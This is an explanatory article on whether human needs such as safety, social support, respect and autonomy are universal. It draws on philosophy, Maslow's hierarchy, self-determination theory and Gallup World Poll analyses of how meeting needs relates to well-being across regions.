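# Universal human needs and well-being around the world

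## What are needs and well-being, and how can surveys connect them?

Human needs are the things people must have to avoid harm or to live well, whether or not they want them. Common candidates are food, safety, companionship, respect and some control over one's own life. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether any such list applies to everyone. Since 2005, researchers have been able to test part of this question with interviews in well over a hundred countries. They can check whether people who have these things report better lives, and whether this is true in every culture. The answer matters to governments deciding what to provide and, more recently, to people who build AI systems for users with very different customs.

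### Needs and wants

A tenant needs rent money to avoid eviction. A holiday home is a want, since a decent life doesn't require one. The tenant might still talk of "needing" a deposit for the holiday home, but only because of a goal they happen to have. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, calls this a goal need. A welfare need is for something that brings a person's life closer to a certain minimum quality, whether or not the person desires it. Gillian Brock and David Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, give the example of young children, who often do not want the food they need.

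The philosopher David Wiggins gave an influential definition of need in his essay "Claims of Need" (1987). He separates an instrumental sense of the word, where the purpose could be almost anything, from a categorical sense, where avoiding harm is part of the meaning. As Colton reconstructs the definition, a person needs something if they have it in every realistic future in which they escape harm. "Realistic" excludes futures that are economically or technologically out of reach or that depend on unacceptable acts such as theft. By this test, a tenant needs the rent but not a holiday home, since in plenty of realistic futures the tenant has no holiday home and is unharmed. Harm covers more than death. *Basic needs in normative contexts*, a review of the philosophical literature, includes lack of clothing or learning among the things that can seriously harm someone.

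Wiggins's categorical sense of "need" conflicts with the earlier view of the political theorist Brian Barry, who argued in 1965 that things are always needed for some further end, so only the ends are worth debating. Wiggins thinks this view confuses the two senses of the word. Colton accepts the link between need and harm but argues that people also need whatever reduces a danger, such as seatbelts and vaccinations, even though many would come through unharmed without them.

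Psychologists often use the word "need" differently, and they do say what needs are for. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* (Martela and Ryan, 2023) defines psychological needs as types of satisfying experience that are essential for psychological health and well-being. Martela and Ryan work within self-determination theory, which names autonomy, competence and relatedness as such needs. Meeting a need in this sense reliably raises a person's well-being.

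The two senses overlap a good deal. Lacking companionship, for example, can both harm people and make them miserable. But someone with high blood pressure and no symptoms needs treatment in Wiggins's sense, even though treatment may not change that person's answers to a well-being survey. Ordinary speakers do not keep to either sense. Pölzler, Tomabechi and Hannikainen (2023), in *Broad, subjective, relative*, asked 149 people in Britain and the United States to judge invented cases, and converted the answers to a scale from −3 (rejection) to +3 (endorsement). The participants were split on whether lacking a basic need must cause serious harm (an average of −0.13), and leaned slightly towards the view that a basic need must help a person flourish (0.31). A well-being survey can test fairly directly whether something is a need in the psychologists' sense, but it can detect harm only when the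 harm affects what people report.

### Three parts of subjective well-being

Subjective well-being is how well people's lives go by their own report. Researchers divide it into life evaluation, positive feelings and negative feelings.

Life evaluation is a person's overall judgement of their life. Surveys usually measure it with the Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. *Human flourishing and religious liberty* (Makridis, 2020) gives the polling company Gallup's wording. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top step stands for "the best possible life for you" and the bottom for the worst. They then ask, "On which step of the ladder would you say you personally feel you stand ..." Because people decide for themselves what the best and worst lives are, the question doesn't impose one idea of the good life, but a 6 may not mean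 the same thing in two countries.

Gallup asks about feelings on the day before the interview: "Did you experience the following feelings during a lot of the day yesterday?" The interviewer names feelings one at a time, including enjoyment, worry, sadness, stress and anger, and people answer yes or no. Gallup separately asks, "Did you smile or laugh a lot yesterday?" Researchers then count the answers. For example, Calvo, Zheng and colleagues (2012), in *Well-Being and Social Capital on Planet Earth*, gave each person a positive score from 0 to 2, for enjoyment and for smiling or laughing, and a negative score from 0 to 4, for worry, sadness, depression and anger.

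A test of whether needs predict well-being has to measure the two with separate items. Gallup's index of positive experience, which Makridis used, also counts whether people felt well rested, learned something interesting and were treated with respect. Learning and respect are themselves candidate needs, so a researcher who included them in the well-being score and then asked whether respect predicts well-being would partly be correlating a question with itself. Martela and Ryan would like national statistics to treat need satisfaction as a component of well-being in its own right, which is reasonable for a statistics office but unsuitable for this kind of test.

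Life evaluation, measured with the ladder, is only loosely connected to positive and negative feelings, so a single "happiness" score would hide differences between the three. Calvo and colleagues measured these connections in data from 142 countries using correlations, which run from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Life evaluation correlated at only 0.22 with positive feelings and −0.18 with negative feelings, while positive and negative feelings correlated at −0.37 with each other. The three measures also relate differently to volunteering and income. Volunteering went with higher life evaluation and more positive feelings, but outside low-income countries it had no association with negative feelings. *Wealth and happiness across the world* (Diener and colleagues, 2010) found that income was a moderately strong predictor of life evaluation and a much weaker predictor of feelings.

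### How the Gallup World Poll reaches people

Most of the worldwide evidence on needs comes from the Gallup World Poll. Gallup started the poll in 2005 and now surveys more than 150 countries, home to 98% of the world's adults, according to its *World Poll Methodology*. It typically interviews at least 1,000 people per country, and at least 2,000 in some large countries such as China and Russia. The target population is everyone aged 15 and over who lives outside institutions, in both rural and urban areas, although interviewers avoid dangerous areas.

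Gallup surveys people by telephone where at least 80% of them have one or where phone surveys are customary, and it dials random numbers or uses a nationally representative list. Elsewhere, interviewers go door to door. Gallup first selects clusters of households, giving clusters with more people a higher chance of selection where population figures exist. Interviewers then follow a random route through each cluster and try each chosen household up to three times. Within the household, they select one person at random, for example by choosing whoever had the most recent birthday. A face-to-face interview takes about an hour and a phone interview about 30 minutes. Gallup then weights the answers so that groups that were harder to reach count in proportion to their share of the population.

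For example, Gallup's *Guatemala 2025 Methodology* (2026) reports 1,002 face-to-face interviews across 16 groupings of region and settlement type. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), which covers a set of questions included in Gallup's survey, describes the mix of methods used worldwide. In the 2025 round, interviewers worked face to face in 93 countries and territories and by telephone in 46, while people in China filled in a web form.

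Translators put the questionnaire into each country's main languages, and a translator then translates it back into the source language as a check. According to Makridis, interviewers must keep to the script, and Gallup's procedure calls for recontacting at least 15% of households to confirm that the selection followed the rules. A percentage from a purely random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and clustering usually widens it. Because Gallup draws a new sample each time, the poll can track changes in a country over the years but not in individual people.

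Researchers measure need fulfilment in the same interview. For social support, Calvo and colleagues used a question about whether people in trouble have friends or relatives "you can count on to help you whenever you need them", scoring yes as 1 and no as 0. Researchers can then check whether people who scored 1 also place themselves higher on the ladder.

### Correlation and variance explained

In an invented village of 160 adults, an interviewer asks each adult about four needs and about the ladder. The average ladder answer is 5, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 steps.

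| Needs met | Villagers | Average ladder step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 60 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.2 |

Villagers stand, on average, 0.6 of a step higher on the ladder for each additional need met. The standard deviation is 1 need for needs met and 2 steps for the ladder, so villagers who are one standard deviation higher on needs are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations higher on the ladder, which is the correlation.

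Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the ladder answers have a variance of 4. Suppose someone guesses each villager's answer from the table alone, saying 3.8 for anyone with no needs met, 4.4 for anyone with one, and so on. These guesses have a variance of only 0.36. Dividing 0.36 by 4 gives 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. Researchers say that needs "explain" 9% of the variance, meaning only that needs predict that share of the differences. Needs may not cause those differences, because income might raise both the number of needs met and the ladder answers, or cheerful people might find friends more easily.

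Villagers with all four needs met place themselves an average of 2.4 steps higher on the ten-step ladder than those with none, although the number of needs met explains only 9% of the variation in answers. The percentage is low because most villagers belong to the middle groups, where the averages differ little, and because people with the same number of needs met still give very different answers, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 steps. If the answers follow a bell curve, a villager with no needs met will stand higher than one with all four in nearly one out of five pairings. Needs therefore predict a particular person's answer poorly, but someone deciding whether deprivation is worth relieving will usually care more about the average difference between people at the extremes.

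Some of the unexplained variance is noise. Calvo and colleagues put the reliability of individual well-being answers at 0.6 to 0.7, which means that about a third of the differences between people reflect passing moods, slips and other things that would change if the interviewer asked again. Even a complete list of needs could not predict that part. The reliability of country averages is higher, at 0.88 to 0.98, because individual quirks cancel out when researchers average over a thousand people.

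For that reason, correlations between country averages are often much higher than correlations between people. They also describe differences between countries rather than between the people within them. Suppose a second village has better roads and a hospital, and its people have more of their needs met and stand two steps higher on the ladder. Even if a person's own needs made no difference within either village, the second village would still have the higher ladder average. It would be a mistake to conclude from the averages that meeting one villager's needs would move that villager up the ladder. To learn about people, researchers have to compare them with others in the same country, because comparisons between countries also reflect everything else that differs between the places.

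### Three meanings of "universal"

Calling a need universal can mean that everyone has it, that meeting it is associated with higher well-being everywhere, or that it matters equally everywhere. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

To show that everyone has a need, in Wiggins's sense, researchers would have to show that people in all kinds of societies come to harm without it. Correlations in survey data are a poor guide to this. Everyone who answers a survey has air to breathe, so air cannot predict differences in their ladder answers, even though they all need it. Owners of holiday homes may well stand higher on the ladder than other people, even if they did not need the homes. A need can also be universal when people meet it in different ways. Brock and Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separate a need from its satisfiers, the particular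 things that meet it in a given place. For example, the Inuit and people in a region full of mosquitoes both need health, but they have to take different precautions to protect it.

On average, the participants whom Pölzler and colleagues questioned rejected the idea that something counts as a basic need only if almost everyone in almost every culture has it (−1.54 on a scale from −3 to +3). They were judging what the term means, so they could still believe that all people need food. The sample was small and made up of English speakers, most of them young women, so the result is weak evidence of how people in the rest of the world use the idea.

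The World Poll is best suited to testing the claim that meeting a need goes with well-being everywhere. Testing it requires asking the same question in many countries and calculating a separate correlation for each, since a single worldwide figure can hide places where the link is absent or reversed. Calvo and colleagues found that people with someone to count on reported higher life evaluation, more positive feelings and fewer negative ones in most countries. Even if a weak link existed in all 142 countries, surveys would probably miss it in a few, because chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.05 in either direction in a sample of 1,000.

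Equal importance is a stronger claim, and evidence on social support already casts doubt on it. Calvo and colleagues found the associations stronger in high- and middle-income countries than in poor ones. But a correlation also depends on how much needs vary within a country. If the villagers' needs varied only half as much, with each need still worth 0.6 of a step and everything else unchanged, the correlation would drop from 0.3 to about 0.16. A need can thus look less important in a country because nearly everyone there has it met, or nearly no one does. Researchers who compare countries should look at the steps gained per need as well as the correlation. They also need evidence of measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each country. Otherwise, the difference between 0.6 of a step per need in Peru and 0.3 in Pakistan could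 come from how people use the ladder.

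## Where did the idea of universal psychological needs come from?

To compare how much different needs matter across countries, researchers first have to choose which needs to ask about. Many of the needs they consider go back to the American psychologist Abraham Maslow. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) sorted human needs into five groups and argued that they tend to emerge in a certain order. He drew mainly on clinical experience, complained that sound data were scarce, and offered the theory as a framework for later research.

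### Maslow's five groups of needs

The physiological needs include food, water and sleep. Maslow saw no point in listing them all, because the length of the list depends on how finely one divides them. The safety needs are for protection from danger and for an orderly, predictable world. In peaceful societies, he saw traces of them in people's preference for secure jobs, savings accounts and insurance. The love needs are for affection and a place in a group, and involve giving love as well as receiving it. The esteem needs are for a sense of one's own strength, achievement and independence, and for the good opinion of others. Self-actualization, the last group, is the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming, which might mean painting for one person and raising children for another. According to *Linking individual differences in satisfaction with each of Maslow's needs* (Montag,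 Sindermann and colleagues, 2020), Maslow later added cognitive and aesthetic needs just below self-actualization, and transcendence above it.

Maslow ordered the groups by "prepotency", the power of an unmet need to crowd out the others. A starving man dreams of food, thinks about food and believes he would be perfectly happy if he could be sure of eating for the rest of his life. Friendship and freedom seem like luxuries to him. Once he eats regularly, hunger stops dominating his thoughts and he starts to worry about safety. When he is fairly safe, he feels the lack of friends or a partner "as never before", and so on up the list.

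Maslow listed seven kinds of exception to the order of needs. For example, some people put esteem before love, usually because they believe that others love the strong. Some artists create whether or not they have met their other needs. People who have lived through chronic unemployment may lose their higher aims for good and stay content as long as they have enough to eat. Martyrs give up everything for an ideal. Maslow also denied that a person must meet one need completely before the next appears. He illustrated this with figures he called arbitrary, suggesting that the average citizen has met 85% of their physiological needs, 70% of their safety needs, 50% of their love needs, 40% of their self-esteem needs and 10% of their need for self-actualization.

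Maslow also argued that a person who lacks two things will want the more basic one, but that people do not always act on what they want, so their behaviour does not directly reveal the order of their needs. These qualifications make the theory more believable but hard to test, because one of them can explain almost any counterexample.

Maslow was cautious about universality. He argued that people in different cultures want different things, but often as ways to reach the same goals, so his five groups of needs should be more widely shared than everyday desires. He added, "No claim is made that it is ultimate or universal for all cultures." He admitted in a footnote that he did not know whether everyone desires freedom, because someone born into slavery might not miss it. He was bolder about the effects of unmet needs, comparing a lack of love to a lack of vitamins and calling a person deprived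 of any basic need "sick". This is close to the philosophers' idea that people come to harm without the things they need.

### Who drew the pyramid?

Textbooks usually show Maslow's theory as a pyramid with five layers, but Maslow did not draw it. Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard searched his writings and his archive in Ohio for *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?* (2019) and found no pyramid. The earliest triangle they found is in a 1957 book by Keith Davis, a management professor, who drew the needs as a flight of steps with a businessman raising a flag. In 1960 Charles McDermid, a consulting psychologist, published what is probably the first true pyramid in "How Money Motivates Men", an article advising managers on setting pay. McDermid did not cite Davis, but he probably borrowed from him, because both wrote "self-realization" where Maslow had written "self-actualization".

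Bridgman and colleagues think the pyramid misleads students because its horizontal lines suggest that a person occupies one level at a time. They prefer a ladder, since a climber's hands and feet rest on several rungs at once. They also blame another management professor, Douglas McGregor, for the idea that a satisfied need no longer motivates anyone. They are only half right, because Maslow himself wrote that "a satisfied need is not a motivator" and that for practical purposes it has disappeared. McGregor's readers missed Maslow's view that most people have met each of their needs only in part, so several needs usually motivate them at once.

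### Why psychologists turned away

Maslow had little interest in testing his theory, but management researchers tested it, and during the 1960s and 1970s a growing number of their studies failed to confirm parts of it. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed this work in 1976 and, as Bridgman and colleagues recount, judged the hierarchy "almost a nontestable theory" because Maslow had defined his ideas loosely.

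Replication Index's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* (2023), a blog post on the history of these tests, describes two kinds of study in the 1976 review. Some used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together and can show whether questions about needs form five clusters. In others, people ranked the needs. Neither kind gave Maslow much support, but neither tested prepotency well. Factor analysis compares different people at one moment, whereas Maslow described what happens to one person as circumstances change. Rankings are also a poor test because he expected people who had never gone hungry to underrate food. When Montag and colleagues asked 850 people to rank the five groups of needs by importance, the answers differed strongly from his order, but a defender of Maslow could explain this in the same way.

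A second reason for the retreat was the belief that culture and upbringing decide what people want and what makes them happy. The most ambitious behaviourists treated the newborn as a blank slate. If they were right, a list of needs compiled from American patients would mostly describe the effects of an American upbringing. Cultural materialists, who explain human cultures mainly by economic conditions, gave psychology only a minor role. Psychologists had also grown wary of grand theories. Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, suggested that this was a reaction against earlier generations who had built such theories on intuition.

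### The return of needs

Some of Maslow's ideas reappeared in research on well-being. In 1989 the American psychologist Carol Ryff compared what he and other theorists had written about mental health and adult development, and identified six dimensions of psychological well-being: self-acceptance, good relationships with others, autonomy, environmental mastery (the ability to manage one's life and surroundings), purpose in life and personal growth. Ryff presented them as parts of living well, not as needs whose fulfilment leads to it, so tests of needs that use her scales have the same overlap problem as those that use Gallup's index of positive experience. Her definition of autonomy is also narrower than the one later surveys aim to measure, because it stresses independence and resistance to social pressure.

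Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued for a single need, the need to belong, and gathered evidence for it from many existing studies. They criticized Maslow for asserting this need without offering data or reviewing earlier findings. By their definition, people need frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, within lasting bonds in which each person cares about the other's welfare. Chatting with a series of strangers does not meet this need, and neither does having a loving relative one never sees.

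Baumeister and Leary also set out nine tests for a fundamental motivation. For example, it should operate in nearly all circumstances, affect emotions and thinking, apply to all people and not derive from some other motive. One test distinguishes needs from wants, because people who go without something they need should suffer lasting damage to their health or adjustment, not just temporary distress. They concluded that the evidence fits a need to belong. People form bonds easily and resist breaking them, and those without close ties tend to have worse health and adjustment. The hypothesis could have failed, for instance if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation. But Baumeister and Leary also counted the number of behaviours it could explain in its favour, which is weaker support because a broad enough motive can be fitted to almost anything people do together. Their paper was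 still very influential. Gabriel (2021), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister and Leary's Seminal Paper*, credits it with transforming social psychology.

### Self-determination theory

Self-determination theory began with the narrower question of why people do things for their own sake. In early experiments, praise for good work made people more interested in an activity, while paying them for something they already enjoyed could reduce their interest. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the founders of the theory, took the first result as a sign that people need to feel capable and the second as a sign that they need to feel their actions are their own. Later studies looked at how people come to embrace duties they do not enjoy, such as schoolwork. A sense of connection with the person encouraging the duty also mattered, so connection became the theory's third need.

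Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, define the three needs as follows:

- **Autonomy** is the experience of acting willingly, in a way one endorses. Its opposite is feeling pressured or pushed in an unwanted direction.
- **Competence** is the experience of being effective and of using and extending one's skills. Its opposite is a sense of failure or helplessness.
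- **Relatedness** is the experience of warmth, care and mattering to others. Its opposite is loneliness or exclusion.

A daughter who gladly follows her parents' advice is autonomous in this sense, though she is not independent of them. The definitions also distinguish a frustrated need from an unmet one. An employee whose colleagues are distant has little relatedness at work, but if they shut her out, her need for relatedness is frustrated, which predicts distress more strongly than the lack alone.

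Vansteenkiste and colleagues give five main criteria for calling something a basic need.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Psychological | The need concerns the mind's functioning, not the body's. |
| Essential | Satisfaction contributes to well-being and growth, and frustration predicts ill-being. |
| Inherent | The need is part of evolved human nature. |
| Distinct | It has its own kind of experience and does not arise only because another need is frustrated. |
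| Universal | Satisfaction and frustration have these effects in everyone, whatever their culture, personality or desires. |

They add that a basic need should affect many areas of life, show up in concrete experiences, direct behaviour, and help explain why some social conditions are better for people than others.

The criteria keep the list of needs short. Food and sleep fail the first criterion, although the theory's supporters accept that people need them. Self-esteem stands out when people describe satisfying events, but Vansteenkiste and colleagues exclude it as not distinct, arguing that people worry about their worth mainly when other needs are frustrated. They treat the desire for security similarly, whereas Maslow ranked safety second only to the needs of the body. Doing good for others came closer to qualifying, because people who feel that they help others report higher well-being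 even after researchers account for the three established needs. But when Martela and Ryan studied people who felt they had a negative effect on others, the feeling did not help predict ill-being once they accounted for frustration of those three needs. They concluded that doing good improves well-being without being a basic need. Novelty and morality have passed some early tests and remain candidates.

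The decision to leave out self-esteem depends on the claim that meeting the three needs raises self-esteem, rather than the other way round. A correlation between them cannot show which causes which. The "essential" criterion also makes improved well-being part of the definition of a need, so a finding that basic needs predict well-being is informative only if researchers chose the needs before looking at the result.

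Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) found that the number of new articles naming the theory in the title or abstract rose from 33 in 2000 to 1,795 in 2020. Ryan also co-wrote both reviews that set out the theory's criteria, so independent tests are especially important.

### Predictions that separate the theories

The theories disagree about whether the order of needs matters. In the invented village, meeting one more need raised a villager's place on the ladder by the same amount, whichever needs were already met. If prepotency also applies to well-being, a friend should add very little for a starving villager and much more for a well-fed one. Self-determination theorists expect autonomy, competence and relatedness to help hungry people too, and Baumeister and Leary thought belonging might be almost as compelling a need as food. Testing Maslow this way goes beyond what he wrote, because he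 was describing what people want, and a starving man who never thinks about his friends may still be better off for having them.

Baumeister and Leary hold that, in the long run, a new friend can take the place of an old one, and that people who have enough close ties should feel less drive to form more. But Martela and Ryan hold that satisfying one need cannot fully compensate for another. This is a stronger claim than saying that each need makes its own contribution to well-being. If each need only made its own contribution, a villager who lost her friends but mastered a trade could still have, on average, the same well-being as before.

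A stricter test is to check whether anyone does well when a given need is unmet. If autonomy is necessary for high well-being, almost nobody with low autonomy should have high well-being, even if their other needs are met. Howard and colleagues describe two recent studies that tested this among employees. Anja Olafsen and Elise Marescaux, using three samples, found that autonomy was generally necessary for well-being at work but that relatedness was not consistently so. Ding and Kuvaas (2025) found that all three needs had to be met for employees to thrive. The evidence that relatedness is necessary is therefore weaker than the evidence for autonomy, at least at work, perhaps because employees have friends and family elsewhere.

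Finally, psychologists disagree about whether a need matters to people who do not value it. Those in the tradition of David McClelland study how strongly different people desire achievement, power or closeness, which suggests that someone with little desire for closeness might gain little from it. Maslow also thought that people could lose a need, and gave the example of unemployed workers who settle for having enough food. Vansteenkiste and colleagues predict instead that such differences in desire only slightly change the effects of satisfying a need. They expect a person who has never cared about autonomy to still feel better with it and worse under pressure.

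Supporters of self-determination theory differ in how strongly they state the claim that psychological needs are universal. Martela and Ryan say that a need should have roughly equal effects in all cultures. Vansteenkiste and colleagues require only that satisfying a need benefits people everywhere and frustrating it harms them, and they warn against reading the claim too rigidly. If autonomy mattered twice as much in one country as in another, that would count against Martela and Ryan's version but not against the weaker one.

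## Do people whose needs are met report better lives in every region?

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), University of Illinois psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener analyzed Gallup World Poll interviews with 60,865 people in 123 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. On the whole, people who had met more of their needs reported better lives in every region. But in some places, some needs had almost no link with how people rated their lives, and the sample seems to have left out most people without jobs.

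### Scoring six needs

Tay and Diener had to use questions that Gallup had already asked. Diener was also a senior scientist at Gallup and had helped design the survey, according to *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world*, a University of Illinois press release about the study. They picked questions for six needs: basic needs, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. Most of the list comes from Maslow, while mastery and autonomy also resemble two of the three needs in self-determination theory. Some of Maslow's needs are missing. For example, basic needs cover food and shelter but not sleep.

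Tay and Diener measured each need with two or three questions and counted it as met only if the person answered all of them favourably. The table applies this rule to an invented baker.

| Need | Favourable answers | The baker's answers | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | Had enough money for food and for shelter in the past year, and did not go hungry | All favourable | Yes |
| Safety | Feels safe walking alone at night; no theft and no assault in the past year | Feels safe and nobody assaulted her, but a thief took her bicycle | No |
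| Social support | Has someone to count on in trouble; felt love yesterday | Both favourable | Yes |
| Respect | Received respectful treatment all day yesterday; felt proud of something | Felt proud of her bread, but a customer shouted at her | No |
| Mastery | Learned or did something interesting yesterday; has the chance to do what they do best at work every day | Both favourable | Yes |
| Autonomy | Could choose how to spend their time all day yesterday; has freedom in life | Feels free in general, but had to wait in all afternoon for a delivery | No |

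The baker gave 11 favourable answers out of 14 but met only three of the six needs. A neighbour whose three unfavourable answers were all about safety would meet five. The rule makes sense for basic needs, since someone with plenty of food but no home has not met them. It is harsher for respect and autonomy, because those questions ask about "all day yesterday", and one rude customer or dull errand can be enough for a no.

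The autonomy questions also differ from self-determination theory's definition of autonomy. A father who willingly spent yesterday looking after a sick child might say that he could not choose how to spend his time, but self-determination theorists would call him autonomous because he endorsed what he was doing.

People answer some questions favourably much more often than others. In a data file that Gallup (2013) compiled from interviews between 2005 and 2012, 73% of those with a recorded answer said they had the chance to do what they do best at work, 85% said they had been treated with respect all day, 70% said they could choose how to spend their time, and only 50% said they had learned or done something interesting. These percentages come from raw counts of interviews, so they do not describe the world's population, but they suggest that at most about half of people could have met the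 need for mastery.

A question's correlation with the ladder depends partly on how evenly its answers are split. Suppose that people who learned something and people who received respectful treatment both stand half a step higher on the ladder than those who did not. Learning would still have a correlation with the ladder about 40% higher than respect, only because the answers to the learning question are split evenly while most people say yes to the question about respect.

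### How much the needs predict worldwide

Together, the six needs explained 13% of the variance in life evaluation, 23% in positive feelings and 10% in negative feelings. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.36, 0.48 and 0.32, all higher than the 0.3 in the invented village. The needs that contribute most differ across these three measures, with basic needs mattering most for life evaluation.

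The percentages look small partly because single answers about well-being are noisy. If noise made up a third of the differences between people, for example, the needs would explain about a fifth of the remaining differences in life evaluation, about a third of those in positive feelings and 15% of those in negative feelings. This adjustment assumes that the noise in well-being answers is unrelated to the answers about needs. If a good mood on the day of the interview made both sets of answers more positive, the adjusted figures would be too high.

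In the University of Illinois press release, Diener concluded that "Maslow's theory is largely correct". The percentages support one part of the theory, that meeting the needs on Maslow's list is associated with well-being. They do not show whether people have to meet those needs in a particular order, which Tay and Diener tested separately, or whether the list is complete. Most of the differences between people remain unexplained, and an unknown share of them may be due to needs that Gallup did not ask about.

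### Safety and Southeast Asia

To check for regional differences, Tay and Diener calculated 144 correlations, one for each combination of the six needs, three parts of well-being and eight regions. Two groups of correlations were weak. Safety had little relation to well-being in almost every region. In Southeast Asia, social support, respect and autonomy had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.04 with life evaluation.

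Safety probably matters more than these results suggest, because the questions covered only crime and walking alone at night. Maslow's safety needs also included an orderly world, a secure job and savings. The results could also hide some of the harm that crime does, because a stolen bicycle is a minor loss for many people, and those with more possessions have more for thieves to take.

Job security does seem to matter. Using World Poll data, De Neve and Ward (2017) found in *Happiness at Work* that even people who were not unemployed rated their lives lower when unemployment was higher among others of their sex, age group and country. Their daily feelings were no worse. De Neve and Ward think this is because these people fear losing their own jobs. The evidence is indirect, since Gallup did not ask how secure they felt, but it suggests that a broader set of safety questions would have predicted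 life evaluation better.

The World Poll also misses many of the people who are least safe. Gallup's *World Poll Dataset Details* (2023) records that interviewers in Chad in 2006 did not cover the east of the country because of conflict on the border with Sudan. A survey that avoids war zones can show how theft relates to well-being, but it cannot compare people fleeing their homes with people living in peace. The weak correlations for safety are therefore poor evidence that people do not need it.

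The Southeast Asian results are harder to explain away. If half of the people in the region had met the need for autonomy and ladder answers had a standard deviation of 2 steps, a correlation of 0.04 would mean that those who had met the need averaged only 0.16 of a step higher than those who had not. With a correlation of 0.02, the gap would be 0.08. Some of these results could be due to chance. The eight regions average about 7,600 respondents each, and in a random sample of that size a correlation of 0.02 can easily appear when there is no link.

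One possible explanation is that the region's countries differ. Suppose people in a richer country rate their lives higher but report less respect than people in a poorer one. Combining the two countries would lower the correlation between respect and life evaluation, even if respected people rated their lives higher within each country.

De Neve and Ward avoided this problem in their study of employment by comparing people within countries, and they also found unusually weak links in this part of the world. Unemployed people rated their lives lower than full-time employees in every region, but the gap was smaller in South Asia and Southeast Asia than elsewhere. In those two regions, unemployment had no statistically significant relation to positive feelings, though it was associated with more negative ones. So many circumstances, not only needs, may predict well-being less well in Southeast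 Asia. People there might use the ladder differently, or families might cushion the effects of misfortune. Neither study shows which explanation is right.

Tay and Diener's three weak correlations concern life evaluation, so friends and respect may still make a difference to how people in Southeast Asia feel from day to day. Each of the six needs predicts some part of well-being in many places, but the weak correlations show that not every need predicts every part of it in every region.

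Regional results also don't show whether a link exists in every country. For example, autonomy could go with higher life evaluation in the Philippines and slightly lower life evaluation in Vietnam, even if the regional correlation were close to zero. The country samples average about 495 respondents, so chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.09 in either direction within a country.

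### People with no needs met and people with all six

Tay and Diener also compared the 1,730 people who had met none of the six needs with the 5,385 who had met all of them.

| Answer | No needs met | All six met |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder step 0 to 5 | 82% | 32% |
| Ladder step 6 to 8 | 17% | 54% |
| Ladder step 9 or 10 | 1% | 14% |
| Both positive feelings yesterday | 17% | 89% |

The differences are large. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with all six needs met would be in a higher band of the ladder in about 58% of pairs, in the same band in 36% and in a lower band in 6%. But the two groups make up only 12% of the sample, so the extremes can differ clearly even though the needs explain only a small share of the variance, as in the invented village.

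Meeting all six needs is not sufficient for a good life evaluation. About 1,700 people who had met all six put themselves on step 5 of the ladder or below. Some might be ill, in debt or grieving, which their answers about needs might not show. Others might have high standards, which would lower their rating because the top of the ladder is the best life they can imagine for themselves.

Meeting all six needs comes closer to guaranteeing positive feelings. Of the people who had met all six, 89% reported both enjoyment and smiling or laughing the day before. But several of the questions about needs are also about the previous day, and one is about whether the person felt love, which is itself a positive feeling. The figure may be high partly because people who had a good day answered both sets of questions positively.

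Whether meeting these needs is necessary for doing well depends on what counts as doing well. Only 1% of people with no needs met, fewer than 30 individuals, placed themselves on step 9 or 10 of the ladder, compared with 14% of those with all six needs met. Moderately good life evaluations were more common, as 18% of people with no needs met chose step 6 or higher. In the same group, 17% reported both positive feelings, so people can enjoy a day while many of their needs are unmet.

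The scoring rule makes these exceptions weaker evidence than they seem. A person who gave one unfavourable answer for each need would score zero, even after answering the other 8 of the 14 questions favourably. Some of the 1,730 people counted as having no needs met therefore had a home, a good friend and interesting work. A group that answered all 14 questions unfavourably might have included almost nobody with a high life evaluation, but it would probably have been too small to study.

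The comparison also cannot show that any particular need is necessary. The people in the lower group lacked all six, so their low ladder answers could be due to hunger, loneliness or a combination. To test whether respect is necessary, researchers would have to look for people who do well with every need met except respect. The workplace studies that Howard and colleagues described used this kind of test. In the philosophers' sense of need, hungry people need food even if they laughed the day before.

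### Who is missing from the sample

According to Gallup (2013), the World Poll rarely interviews fewer than 1,000 people per country, so an average of 495 is about half a normal sample. Tay and Diener must have dropped many respondents who had not answered all the questions in the analysis.

The most likely cause is the mastery question that begins "In your work". Gallup's file of interviews from 2005 to 2012 covers almost 1.1 million people, but only 160,059 of them answered this question. Almost the same number, 163,740, answered a question about whether they were satisfied with their job or the work they do, so interviewers probably put both questions to the same group, most likely people with jobs.

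This does not settle the matter, because Gallup does not say in its description of the file who was supposed to answer. Leaving out people without jobs also cannot explain all the missing answers. More than half of the world's adults work, but only 15% of the respondents have an answer recorded, so Gallup must have asked the question in only some years or countries. The autonomy question, about choosing how to spend one's time, has answers from 298,242 people, and its gaps could have reduced the sample further. Still, the sample is about half the usual size, which is roughly what one would expect if Tay and Diener had kept only people with work.

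If Tay and Diener's analysis left out unemployed people, it lost a group that tends to be worse off. De Neve and Ward found that employed people placed themselves about 0.6 of a step higher on the ladder than unemployed people, who also reported about 30% more negative experiences. The gap remained when they compared people with similar incomes, and they attribute it partly to the status, social contact, daily structure and goals that a job provides. Several of these closely resemble the needs Tay and Diener studied, so their analysis may be missing many of the people whose need for mastery or respect was most clearly unmet.

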